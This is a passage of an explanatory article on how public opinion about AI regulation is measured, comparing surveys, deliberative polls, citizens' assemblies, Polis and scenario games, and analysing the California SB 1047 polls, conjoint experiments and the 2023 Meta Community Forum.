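# Games, Deliberative Polls and Other Ways of Measuring What the Public Wants from AI Rules

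## The methods, and what makes a measured opinion valid

Governments, AI companies and researchers regularly ask the public what rules should apply to artificial intelligence. Some commission ordinary opinion surveys. Others bring a sample of citizens together to study the question before they answer it, open a website where thousands of people vote on one another's proposals, or run a game set in an imagined future. All of these are elicitation methods, which are procedures for drawing out people's opinions and recording them. Those who publish the results tend to present them as what the public wants. Whether that is accurate depends on who took part and how they were asked.

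The differences are easiest to see with a single rule. Suppose a government is considering whether to require companies to get a licence before training the largest AI models.

### One rule, five methods

A pollster would read the rule to perhaps 1,500 people, ask whether they favour or oppose it, and report the result as a percentage. More elaborate surveys have respondents choose between pairs of made-up policies, as *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) did.

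The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in 1988, and Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* describes the steps. The poll starts the same way, with a random sample answering a questionnaire. The organisers then send the participants balanced briefing material and invite them to one place for a weekend, where they talk in small groups with trained moderators and question competing experts and politicians. At the end they answer the original questions again, so the poll records how their opinions changed. At a 2011 event on Korean unification, the share who thought South Korea should possess nuclear weapons fell from 53% to 34%. News can also change opinions between the two questionnaires, so careful organisers recruit a control group that answers both but does not attend.

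A citizens' assembly is usually smaller than a Deliberative Poll and produces written recommendations. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* defines it as a broadly representative group, selected by lottery, that learns and deliberates to form collective recommendations. The lottery has two stages, according to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies. Organisers invite a very large number of randomly chosen people, then draw the members from those who volunteer, usually within demographic quotas. Members draft the recommendations in their own words, and in the model process of the OECD's *Deliberative Democracy Toolbox Overview*, the public authority answers each one with reasons. On the licence, members might recommend one only for models that hospitals use, an option no pollster had thought to offer, but the assembly would not estimate what percentage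 of the population agrees.

Polis is open-source software for consultations that are often open to anyone. Participants can write short statements, such as "licences should expire after two years", and vote agree, disagree or pass on other people's. According to Revel and Pénigaud's *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (2025), the software arranges the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, groups people who voted alike, and can identify statements that win approval in every group. It produces a ranked list, but a high rank does not mean majority support. In Revel and Pénigaud's example, 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve of one statement, while 30% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans approve of another. The second ranks higher because its lowest approval in either party is 30%, compared with 10% for the first. If the parties are of equal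 size, though, the first has 45% support overall and the second 32.5%.

In a scenario game, players respond to an imagined future. A game is massively multiplayer when thousands play online. The licence might come up in 2032, after an accident. One player might be a technology minister who can spend scarce political capital on it, and another the head of an AI company. The game records each player's moves. Its designers also make many choices that a pollster never faces, about roles, goals, points, options, storyline and time limits. Together, these choices make up the game framing, which is how the game presents the question.

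The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, uses the term "alignment assembly" for a public-input process meant to steer AI development or policy. The term refers to the purpose of the process, which can use any of the five methods above.

### Opinions, forecasts, ideas and moves

An opinion on the licence is a judgement about whether the government should adopt it, while a forecast is a judgement about whether it will. An idea is a new proposal, which may be worth having even if only one person thought of it. A strategic move is a choice that serves a goal inside a game. The same person can oppose licences, expect the legislature to pass them, suggest a cheaper version, and vote for them in a game because they are playing the safety minister.

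Games often record forecasts, ideas and moves. Counting these as support for a rule is a mistake that no statistical correction can fix. Researchers can still check forecasts against events and assess ideas on their merits, and neither requires a representative sample of players. Moves are harder to use because a move is evidence of an opinion only if the player would make the same choice outside the game, and the only way to find out is to ask the player separately.

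Survey answers, like moves in a game, can serve purposes other than stating an opinion. *How We Do Things with Surveys* (Neblo, Minozzi and Green, 2025) argues that a survey is a lopsided conversation, in which people use the few answers on offer to show loyalty to a party, resist a researcher they suspect of bias, or present themselves as good citizens. In one hypothetical example, someone so keen to vote that they speed to the polls has an accident, misses the deadline, and later tells an interviewer "I voted". The answer is false, but it may be a better sign of civic commitment than the truth would be. Likewise, a respondent who says they strongly favour AI licences may be judging the licences themselves or sending a message to technology companies. An important difference is that a game's designer assigns players a goal, whereas survey respondents have their own.

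### A simple model of error

Validity is the degree to which a result measures what its publisher claims it measures, which here is the public's opinion on AI rules. A simple sum helps to keep the threats to it apart:

recorded result = population's opinion + selection error + framing error + random error

Selection error arises when the people who take part differ from the population. The most common cause is self-selection, where people choose whether to join an AI consultation. A representative sample has to match the population in both demographics and prior opinions, which *Democracy When the People Are Thinking* (Fishkin, 2019) lists as separate criteria. The distinction matters because a panel can contain the right numbers of women, pensioners and graduates and still consist largely of people who were already worried about AI. Framing error is the shift in answers caused by wording,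 question order, the options on offer or, in a game, the game framing. Random error is the chance variation between one randomly drawn sample and another.

Suppose true support for the licence is 55%, but support among the kind of people who volunteer for an AI game is 63%, so selection error is 8 points. The game opens with a disaster, which adds 6 points of framing error, so on average it will record 69%. The table shows the range within which 95% of such games' results would fall, for different numbers of players.

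| Players | Average result | Range from random error |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 69% | 55% to 83% |
| 400 | 69% | 64% to 74% |
| 4,000 | 69% | 68% to 70% |
| 40,000 | 69% | 68.5% to 69.5% |

With 40 players, the range is just wide enough to include the true figure, but with 40,000 it is one point wide and about fourteen points away from it. The calculation assumes that later players resemble earlier ones. Organisers can reduce selection error by recruiting a different kind of person, and framing error by using a new storyline, but adding players does not reduce either error on its own. The two errors can also cancel out. If the storyline had pushed support down by 8 points, the game would have recorded the correct figure of 55% by accident.

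The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out exactly how selection error behaves. As Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows, for any sample:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here *f* is the share of the population that takes part and σ is the spread of opinion in the population. The important term is ρ, the correlation between taking part and holding the opinion being measured. Random sampling, unlike self-selection, keeps ρ very close to zero. Meng estimated from a large survey of the 2016 US presidential election that ρ was about −0.005 for reporting a vote for Donald Trump. Even a correlation this small implies that answers from about 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would have been no more accurate than a random sample of about 400.

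By the same formula, if 10,000 of 50 million adults volunteer for the invented game, a correlation of just over 0.002 is enough to produce the 8-point gap. Nobody would notice such a weak correlation by looking at the players.

Meng's result covers only selection. It assumes that recorded answers mean what they appear to mean, and Meng sets response bias aside as a much harder problem that requires knowledge of the subject as well as statistics. This is a serious limit for games, because an organiser can reweight the players to match the census and still be left with all of the framing error.

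### Is there an opinion to measure?

The model assumes that its first term, the population's opinion, exists. *Public Opinion in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that "public opinion" refers both to the beliefs people hold and to the answers they give when measured with imperfect instruments. Political scientists have argued about the gap between the two for more than sixty years.

Much of the argument goes back to Philip Converse's "The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics" (1964). Converse looked at stability, or whether people give the same answer later when they have had no new reason to change it. Researchers had asked the same Americans the same policy questions about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 65% took the same side both times, when 50% could have done so by chance. Converse concluded that many respondents had no real attitude and picked an answer more or less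 at random. Zaller and Feldman's "A Simple Theory of the Survey Response" (1992) similarly reports that only 45% to 55% of respondents gave the same answer after six months, when roughly 30% could have done so by chance.

Converse's argument applies most strongly to remote, technical questions, such as whether AI models should need a licence. Suppose 30% of people have a real view, four in five of them favour the licence, and everyone else picks yes or no at random. The survey will record 59% in favour, which matches neither the 80% among people with a real view nor the 50% among everyone else. If Converse is right, a good method is to make it easy to answer "don't know", repeat the question after some months, and report separately on people whose answers stay the same.

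Christopher Achen and others replied that people do have stable attitudes but that vague questions measure them badly. If they are right, researchers should measure attitudes better, for instance by asking several differently worded questions about the same rule. Zaller and Feldman were unconvinced because, by all estimates, this "measurement error" made up half or more of the variation in typical answers, and nobody could explain what it consisted of.

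Zaller and Feldman argue that most people hold conflicting considerations on most issues and answer from whichever ones come to mind. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans said the United States should admit communist reporters. The figure rose to 73% when interviewers first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters. Someone asked about AI licences may both fear a catastrophe and suspect that licences protect large companies, and an earlier question about accidents would bring the fear to mind. Zaller and Feldman note that such effects occur among all types of respondent, not only the unsophisticated.

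Fishkin agrees that everyday opinion is often thin, and proposes measuring considered opinion instead, which is what a person thinks after learning about a question and hearing opposing arguments. A deliberative poll supports what Fishkin calls a "hypothetical inference" about the conclusions the whole population would reach if it could consider the issue in depth under good conditions. For that inference to be sound, the sample must be large enough and representative in both senses, and the conditions must in fact be good. Fishkin judges the conditions by whether participants engaged with evidence for and against each proposal, whether they gained knowledge and changed their views, whether the discussion avoided distortion, and whether participants had identifiable reasons for their final views. By this standard, an accurate survey of everyday opinion can still be a poor guide for a government,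 and a large shift between the two questionnaires counts in the method's favour.

Nobody can observe what the whole public would think if it deliberated, so nobody can calculate how far a deliberative poll missed it. The poll's validity therefore depends on the quality of its conditions. A slanted briefing would also increase knowledge and change opinions, so the before-and-after results would look much the same. Revel and Pénigaud add that the organisers still decide in advance which options participants may choose between.

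A more radical objection is that people often construct their preferences while answering, so that two logically equivalent procedures yield different ones. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews psychological evidence for this. In one experiment, on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, gamblers compared two bets. The first offered an 11-in-12 chance of winning 12 chips, with a loss of 24 otherwise; the second offered a 2-in-12 chance of winning 79 chips, with a loss of 5 otherwise. Both are worth 9 chips on average. When asked to choose between the bets, the gamblers split about evenly. When asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the second one higher about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the first bet, 87% priced the second one higher.

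The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this finding, but the reversals persisted even after they added financial incentives and controlled for a list of possible flaws. Slovic favours the explanation that a question about price draws attention to the sums of money, while a choice draws it to the odds. If that carries over to games, a scoring system that counts economic growth would make players give growth more weight. Later experimenters eliminated the reversals, but only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, all of which are absent when a person answers a question about AI rules.

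If preferences are constructed in this way, no method can recover a neutral one, and there is no neutral baseline against which to measure framing error. Revel and Pénigaud similarly conclude that a society has no collective will independent of the procedure that expresses it. They do not conclude that all procedures are equally good, since a reasonable representation of the public must still respond when people's preferences really change. Lundgren and Tallberg adopt a workable middle position, defining preferences as comparative judgements that are stable enough to guide decisions but still sensitive to context.

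Researchers can measure the effect of framing by randomly assigning similar people to two or more formats, asking them about the same rule, and comparing the results. If 58% support a licensing rule in a survey and 61% support it in a game, the format matters little. If the figures are 45% and 69%, a government should see both, because neither alone represents the public's view.

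## Opinion surveys: the polls on California's SB 1047 and on later AI rules

Senate Bill 1047 was a 2024 California bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans and allowed the state's attorney general to sue over catastrophic harm if a developer ignored its own plan or fell short of industry practice. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Pollsters asked Californians about it at least six times in the months before the veto, and support ranged from 28% to 77%.

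### One bill, many wordings

Most of those who paid for the polls had already taken a side. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored the bill, commissioned the poll in David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), according to the magazine The American Prospect. Another co-sponsor paid for a national poll with very similar wording, in which 80% of 1,136 voters wanted Newsom to sign the bill, according to Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024) reports a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation and says part of its mission is to "pressure lawmakers to take action", ran three polls in July and August.

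The Chamber's poll drew the strongest criticism. Respondents first read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. They then read that SB 1047 could make small startups pay tens of millions of dollars in fines, and that companies might leave the state. They saw no argument for the bill and no mention of the $100 million threshold, which would exempt almost any small startup. State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, called it a push poll, meaning a message disguised as a question. The Chamber told The American Prospect that the wording came directly from the bill.

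The institute's wording gave both sides' arguments but was open to objection. In the July poll, the AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), the wording described supporters as warning of cyberattacks and biological weapons, and opponents as accusing them of "fear mongering" and complaining of "red tape". The main question also left out the new state agency that the bill, at that stage, would have created. When the pollsters asked about the agency separately, 53% supported it, while 74% supported the bill's safety measures.

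After critics objected to the earlier polls, the AI Policy Institute's director, Daniel Colson, wrote new questions with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who opposed the bill. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill, calls this an "adversarial collaboration". The new questions included opponents' argument that the bill would harm open-source AI and concentrate power within the industry. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, the institute's announcement, reports that 62% of 1,018 likely voters supported the bill and 25% opposed it. The announcement names no outside funder.

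| Poll (2024) | What respondents read | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, 18–22 May, 800 likely voters | Companies must test the most powerful systems and add safeguards against catastrophic harm. No opposing argument. | 77% | Not given |
| AI Policy Institute, 9 July, 1,000 Californians | Companies must run safety tests and face liability for catastrophic harm. Supporters cite biological weapons; opponents cite fear-mongering and red tape. | 59% | 20% |
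| Rosenblatt, 9–12 August, 1,005 likely voters | A new agency would control AI development, startups could face large fines, and jobs could leave. No supporting argument. | 28% | 46% |
| AI Policy Institute with Ball, 13–14 September, 1,018 likely voters | Developers face safety protocols, audits, a state board and lawsuits. Opponents cite open-source AI and concentrated power; supporters cite cyberattacks and biological weapons. | 62% | 25% |

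The clearest comparison is between the Chamber's poll and AI Policy Institute's *Poll*, which ended four days before the Chamber's began. In the institute's poll, 65% supported the bill, compared with 28% in the Chamber's. Given the two margins of error, chance could explain about six points of that 37-point gap. Both pollsters questioned about 1,000 Californians online, so most of the remaining gap probably comes from the wording of the questions rather than from differences in who answered.

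The joint result is close to the institute's earlier figures and far from the Chamber's, which supports the institute's headline number. The institute's figures on the arguments changed much more. In early August, 70% agreed more with the bill's supporters and 16% with its opponents, whose case again included the charge of fear-mongering. In September, after Ball had helped write the opponents' case, the split was 54% to 28%. When the pollsters also named prominent people and groups on each side, such as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton for the bill and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi against it, the split was 48% to 33%. The same respondents had backed the bill by 37 points, so the supporters' lead fell to 26 points and then 15 within one questionnaire.

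Answers to the July poll also varied from question to question. Respondents supported the bill by 59% to 20% but were less sure what officials should do about it. While 52% wanted Newsom to sign it, only 47% wanted their legislators to vote for it, and 38% were not sure how their legislators should vote. Yet almost everyone said whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, apparently because "not sure" was not an option. Some of those answers probably came from people with no real view, as Converse would have predicted.

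Adding a small condition to a question can also reverse a majority. The Chamber's respondents preferred federal to state policy on AI safety by 51% to 25%. In the joint poll, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress did not act, and 34% wanted only the federal government to act. The two results are compatible, since a person can prefer a federal law and accept a state law in the meantime, but each side could quote the result that suited it.

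### Forced choices and the margin of error

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll that asked 1,007 likely voters across the United States to choose between policies. They preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. They also preferred a temporary ban to no regulation, by 63% to 17%.

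A ban is the second choice of many voters who chose it in the last result, so that result alone doesn't show that most voters want one. Opinion on local data centres follows the same pattern. The share choosing a ban was 57% when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules and 38% when the alternative came with safeguards, though the ban was worded the same way both times.

The designers still decide which alternatives to offer and how attractive to make them. In this poll, the standards would prevent AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, while "no regulation" left all responsibility with users. Few opponents of AI rules would describe their position that way. Voluntary review by companies is a more realistic alternative to required review, and 22% chose it, compared with 65% for required review. The institute also reports that support for oversight stayed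 between 59% and 78% across eight "framings". Some of these cover different policies, such as national-security testing, so the range reflects both wording and real differences between proposals.

The institute gives a margin of error of ±4.2 percentage points. For a simple random sample, the usual 95% margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here *p* is the share giving an answer and *n* is the number of respondents. With 1,007 people, the margin is widest at 3.1 points, when *p* is 50%. A margin of 4.2 points corresponds to a random sample of only about 545 people.

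Weighting is the likely reason for the difference. The AI Policy Institute adjusted its results for gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 presidential vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. When some answers count more than others, the total depends more heavily on fewer people. A standard approximation is:

effective sample = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

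Suppose half of all voters lack a degree, but only 200 of a poll's 1,000 respondents do. The pollster would count each of those 200 people as 2.5 and each of the other 800 as 0.625. The sample would then be as precise as a random sample of 640, and the margin of error would rise from 3.1 to 3.9 points. If the institute's 4.2-point margin allows for weighting in this way, its adjustments reduced its effective sample by almost half.

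A pollster can therefore report a smaller margin just by calculating it less cautiously. The Chamber's ±3.09 is exactly what the formula gives for 1,005 people with no allowance for weighting. The institute's July 2024 margin of ±5.2, on a sample of nearly the same size, may better reflect the poll's real uncertainty.

The margin of error on a lead is also wider than the margin on a single percentage. Voters preferred a data centre with safeguards to a flat ban by 47% to 38%. With an effective sample of 545, that 9-point lead has a margin of error of nearly 8 points. The institute calls partisan differences on its main safety questions negligible because they are between two and six points. If Democrats and Republicans each make up about a third of the sample, the margin of error on a gap between them is about 10 points, which is too wide to tell a small difference from none.

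All of this covers only random error. The institute's respondents came from online opt-in panels, whose members volunteer to take surveys, so self-selection remains a risk. Researchers can reduce it by recruiting panel members at random. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used such a probability-based panel to survey 1,320 US adults about AI that summer. Researchers can also compare polls that recruit people in different ways. Fox News reached about 1,000 registered voters by phone and text message, and they too ranked safeguards ahead of innovation.

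In a June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 52% of respondents felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, close to the 56% in the institute's poll that month. But only 9% were more excited than concerned, half the institute's 18%, and 37% chose "equally concerned and excited". The more concerned share has stayed between 50% and 52% in every Pew survey since 2023, up from 37% in 2021. This is good evidence that the national share is stable, though individuals may still be changing their answers in both directions.

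### What randomised choices add

The 78% who chose standards over no regulation were reacting to a whole package, so the result doesn't show which part persuaded them. Lundgren and Tallberg dealt with this by running a conjoint experiment, in which they randomly varied the features of made-up policies. The survey company Dynata conducted it in seven countries in December 2025, with 14,239 respondents from online panels and quotas for age, gender and education.

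Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Every proposal had one of two aims (people's safety or technological innovation), one of two rule-makers (governments or technology firms) and one of two levels (national or international). One pair might set a national safety rule written by firms against an international innovation rule written by governments. Someone who picks the first may be giving up government control to get safety, or may just want national rules, and one answer is not enough to tell which. But over thousands of random pairs, safety proposals and innovation proposals have the same mix of other features, so any difference in how often people choose them must come from the aim.

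Safety had the largest effect, at 12 percentage points. Respondents chose about 56% of the safety proposals they saw and 44% of the innovation proposals. Proposals gained about 3 points when they favored government over firms, and about 3 points when they favored an international approach over a national one.

These figures are not shares of the public. In three out of seven pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not affect the choice. In the remaining pairs, the safety proposal won roughly 60% of the time. This preference is clear but far weaker than 78% to 8%, partly because innovation is a more attractive alternative than no regulation.

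| Country | Sample | Aim | Rule-maker | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 2,066 | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | 2,036 | No clear preference | Government | National |
| Germany | 2,010 | Safety | Government | International |
| India | 2,060 | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | 2,026 | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | 2,029 | Safety | Government | International |
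| United States | 2,012 | Safety | Government | No clear preference |

The safety result is therefore fairly consistent across countries, while the other two overall results are averages across countries that disagree. China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, are the only two countries that do not favour international rules.

Randomisation also protects the results from a bias towards whichever proposal comes first. Respondents chose the first proposal 55.8% of the time, so coming first helped a proposal almost as much as being about safety did. Because each feature appeared equally often in both positions, the bias cancels out. In an ordinary poll that always lists the same option first, it would distort the headline result.

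About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, although excluding them barely changed the results. The samples in India, South Africa and the United Kingdom included few people with little education, and some respondents there were weighted to count as 16 or 17 people. By the approximation above, India's 2,060 respondents were only as informative as about 300. The preference for government rules also grew by 3 to 4 points after the first set of questions, which is as large as the overall effect, perhaps because people were still working out who they thought should make the rules. The preference for safety showed no such change.

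A larger gap in the design is that it doesn't specify an amount for any feature. "Strengthening people's safety" might delay a useful product by a month or by ten years, and a respondent who would accept a month might refuse ten years. A researcher could vary the length of the delay to see when support drops, but Lundgren and Tallberg used only two levels per feature to keep the task manageable.

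Fathom's *AI Governance* reports a more direct attempt to put costs into the question. Fathom, which wants independent experts to have a larger role in AI oversight, published its own national survey in spring 2026. Respondents rated twenty principles, rated them again with a cost attached, and then chose between principles that might conflict. The costs made little difference, and 87% still considered accountability important "even if this creates liability risks for companies". As in the conjoint experiment, though, respondents did not learn how large the cost would be.

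Responses were much closer when people chose directly between two options. While 83% supported slowing the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) until people understand the risks better, only 49% preferred international coordination on AGI to full US control, and 41% preferred US control. Lundgren and Tallberg's American respondents were similarly undecided between national and international rules. Because the two surveys had very different designs, it is less likely that either questionnaire created the division.

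Choice experiments reveal little about how much these issues matter to people, since a person may choose safety in all nine pairs and never vote on it. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

### Can people become informed without discussion?

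Most respondents in these surveys answered after reading a few sentences. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gives people much more to read in what it calls a policymaking simulation. *Artificial Intelligence* (Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus, 2024) describes one with 3,610 registered voters from an opt-in panel. Respondents read a briefing on AI's benefits and dangers. For each proposal, they rated how convincing they found arguments on both sides before making a recommendation. Experts from each side of the debate had reviewed the text, and the researchers had checked that someone with a high-school education could follow it.

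One proposal would require AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job, to pass a government-run test before use. Majorities found four of the five arguments against it convincing, yet 81% ended in favour, including 76% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats. Support was 74% for a new federal AI agency and 77% for an international agency to regulate large-scale AI projects.

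These respondents had seen objections that a normal poll leaves out, but it is unclear whether reading them changed anyone's mind. Kull and colleagues describe no questionnaire before the briefing, no control group that skipped it and no test of what people had learned. They asked how much people had already heard about AI, but that doesn't measure what they knew. Finding an argument convincing may also mean little, since people can agree that a well-written objection is reasonable and still give it no weight.

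The briefing also has its own framing. It compares testing AI programs with testing new drugs, which most readers would consider sensible, and it presents the international agency as similar to existing arrangements for nuclear weapons. Reviewers can remove false or one-sided statements, but even a fair comparison makes one way of seeing the issue more prominent. The 77% support for an international agency is much higher than the 49% in Fathom's survey who preferred coordination to US control. The surveys were two years apart and asked different things, but Fathom's respondents also had to reject national control to choose coordination, while the Maryland respondents could approve the agency without rejecting an alternative.

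Without discussion, everyone reads the same text, no confident speaker can dominate, and thousands of people can take part at low cost. But respondents cannot ask what a test would involve, hear how a rule would affect someone in a different job, or suggest an option the researchers missed. A simulation is best understood as a survey with a much better question. It can show how people answer after reading both sides, which is some of what Fishkin means by considered opinion, but not what they would think after questioning experts and one another.

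In 2026, the Program for Public Consultation asked Americans shorter questions on AI and other subjects and announced that majorities of both parties agreed on 106 policies nationally. *Common Ground in Colorado's Battleground District* (2026) explains that the researchers chose those policies because they had won support from both parties in earlier in-depth surveys. Agreement on each policy may be real, but the count cannot show how much Democrats and Republicans agree about AI rules in general, because the researchers left out proposals on which the parties were likely to disagree.

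## Deliberative polls on AI: the Meta Community Forum and later polls

A deliberative poll adds the discussion that the Maryland simulation lacked. The best-documented one on AI took place over a weekend in October 2023, when 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI chatbots should behave. Meta, which owns Facebook and makes chatbots, ran this "Community Forum" with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) treats it as four separate polls because the survey company YouGov recruited each country's sample independently.

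### How the weekend worked

The 38 proposals on the agenda covered questions such as whether a chatbot may use someone's past conversations without telling them and whether people may use a chatbot for a romantic relationship. Nearly all were about how companies should design a product. None of the 36 items that Chang and colleagues compare across groups was about whether a government should license, test or fine anyone. The results therefore bear on AI rules only indirectly, by suggesting what standards people would want a rule to enforce.

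The forum followed the usual steps of a deliberative poll. An advisory committee had vetted the briefing, which gave background and arguments for and against each proposal. Participants met in small groups by video, without a human moderator. Software developed at Stanford managed the speaking queue, prompted people who had not spoken, intervened when someone was uncivil, and moved the group from one proposal to the next. Near the end of each discussion, it helped the group write questions for a panel of experts with competing views. Group discussions and expert panels alternated through the weekend.

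Both questionnaires included a five-question test about chatbots. The share who knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate", or make things up, rose by 7 percentage points in Brazil, 16 in Spain and the United States, and 21 in Germany. Across the five questions and four countries, the share of correct answers rose in 19 of 20 cases. The briefing contained all the answers, so the gains are good evidence that people absorbed the material.

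### From 16,344 interviews to 1,545 participants

YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its opt-in panels and asked whether they would like to join a series of online discussions. About a third, 5,476 people, said yes. YouGov assigned 3,974 of them to the forum and the other 1,502 to a control group. Of the people invited to the forum, 38.9% took part, while 73.8% of the control group completed the second questionnaire.

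If YouGov divided the volunteers at random, the two groups were alike at the start. They were probably less alike by the end, because forum participants had to give up a weekend, while the control group only had to fill in another form. People who were busy, shy or only mildly interested in AI were likely to drop out of the forum more often. The final comparison therefore partly reflects differences in how keen the volunteers were, as well as whether they deliberated.

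A standard way to avoid this problem is to send the second questionnaire to everyone invited, including those who never came, and compare that whole group with the whole control group. If the forum lowered attendees' support for a proposal by 0.6 points, average support among all the invited people would fall by about 0.23 points, since only 38.9% of them attended. Dividing 0.23 by 38.9% recovers the effect on attendees, as long as an invitation alone changes nobody's mind. The 2023 organisers sent the second questionnaire only to attendees and the control group, so this calculation isn't possible.

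Chang and colleagues call the participants "highly representative" and say the results apply to each country's general population. Their main evidence on prior opinions is that participants and the control group mostly gave similar answers before the event. But everyone in the control group had also volunteered, so the comparison cannot detect a difference between volunteers and the 10,868 people who declined, which is where self-selection would have the most effect.

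The forum may have over-represented chatbot users, since about 60% of participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar less than a year after its release. In the United States, these users were 20 to 30 percentage points more likely than non-users to say that people should be free to use chatbots however they like, including for romance. For every 10 points by which the forum over-represented users, it would have overstated support on that question by two or three points. YouGov weighted the results by age, gender and education, which corrects the problem only to the extent that those traits predict who uses chatbots.

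### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

To isolate the effect of the forum, researchers subtract the control group's change from the participants' change, a method called difference in differences:

net effect = (participants after − participants before) − (control group after − control group before)

One proposal was that chatbots should use past conversations to improve the service "even if the user is not informed". The table shows Americans' average answers on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support), with changes calculated before rounding.

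| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 5.11 | 4.15 | −0.97 |
| Control group | 5.14 | 4.77 | −0.37 |
| Net effect | | | −0.60 |

Participants' support fell by almost one point, but support in the control group, which held no discussion, also fell by more than a third of a point. The raw change therefore overstates the forum's effect by about 60%.

Subtracting the control group's change sometimes leaves almost no effect. German participants' support for making chatbots as humanlike as possible without telling users fell by 0.69 points, a drop far too large to be chance. But the control group's support fell by 0.50 points over the same weeks, and the remaining difference of 0.19 points could easily be chance.

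The method assumes that, without the forum, participants would have changed by the same amount as the control group. The two groups can start from different positions, but this makes it harder to be confident in the assumption.

| Country | Participants | Control group | Items on which the groups differed beforehand | Significant net effects (of 36) | Largest net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
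| Brazil | 336 | 362 | 3 | 7 | −1.15, using past conversations without telling the user |
| Germany | 402 | 236 | 13 | 8 | +1.01, relying mainly on sources from the user's national organisations |
| Spain | 414 | 272 | 2 | 11 | +0.99, using past conversations if the user knows and can delete them |
| United States | 393 | 238 | 1 | 4 | −0.60, using past conversations without telling the user |

A result is "significant" here if chance alone would produce an effect that large less than 5% of the time. With 36 items, about 1.8 would pass that test in each country even if the forum had no effect. The counts for Brazil, Germany and Spain are well above that. The American count is weaker evidence, because chance alone would produce four or more significant results about one time in ten if the items were independent, and probably more often than that, since answers to related items tend to move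 together. Only four of the 144 net effects pass a stricter test of 0.1%. Two are in Spain, and the others are the largest effects in Brazil and Germany.

Germany's results need the most caution. The two German groups already differed on 13 items before the event. Chang and colleagues reply that the gaps were at most 1.1 points and that the groups were always on the same side of the scale. But five of Germany's eight net effects are on those 13 items, and in all five the gap closed or reversed. This is what would happen if one group's first answers had been unusually high or low by chance and then moved back towards normal, an effect called regression to the mean.

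The largest German effect is one of the five. Participants' support for relying on national sources rose from 5.32 to 5.80, while the control group's fell from 6.02 to 5.49. The net effect is a full point, although the groups finished only 0.31 points apart. German participants' support barely changed on another item, which proposed letting people use a chatbot's help in a relationship without the other person knowing. The net effect was +0.45 only because the control group's support fell by 0.57, so it would be a stretch to say that deliberation made Germans more tolerant of secret AI help.

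In Brazil, regression to the mean would have worked against the main finding, because participants started 0.67 points below the control group in their support for using past conversations without telling people. Their support then fell by another 1.06 points, while the control group hardly changed. The finding also holds across four separate national samples, which is better evidence than a strong result in one country. Net support for this practice fell in all four countries, significantly in three, and net support for using past conversations when the user knows and can delete them rose in all four, also significantly in three.

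Some percentages shifted because people formed an opinion rather than changed one. The share of Germans who agreed that chatbots intended for information should be consistent and predictable rose from 63% to 75%. The share who disagreed stayed at about 10%, while the share who answered "do not know" fell from 14% to 3%. If Converse was right that many survey respondents have no real attitude on technical questions, a successful deliberation should produce this kind of shift.

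Still, most opinions changed little. The average net effect across the 36 American items, ignoring direction, was about a quarter of a point on the 0 to 10 scale, and part of that was noise. Chang and colleagues argue that an unchanged opinion also matters, because people kept it after hearing the counterarguments. That is reasonable, but with changes this small, an ordinary survey of the same volunteers would have produced nearly the same American averages on most items, at a much lower cost.

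### A better control group in Norway

Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024) describe a smaller poll with a stronger design in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*. They ran it in Norway in June and September 2022, before ChatGPT came out. They asked whether public authorities should use AI to help decide where to settle refugees, which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work, and which prisoners to parole.

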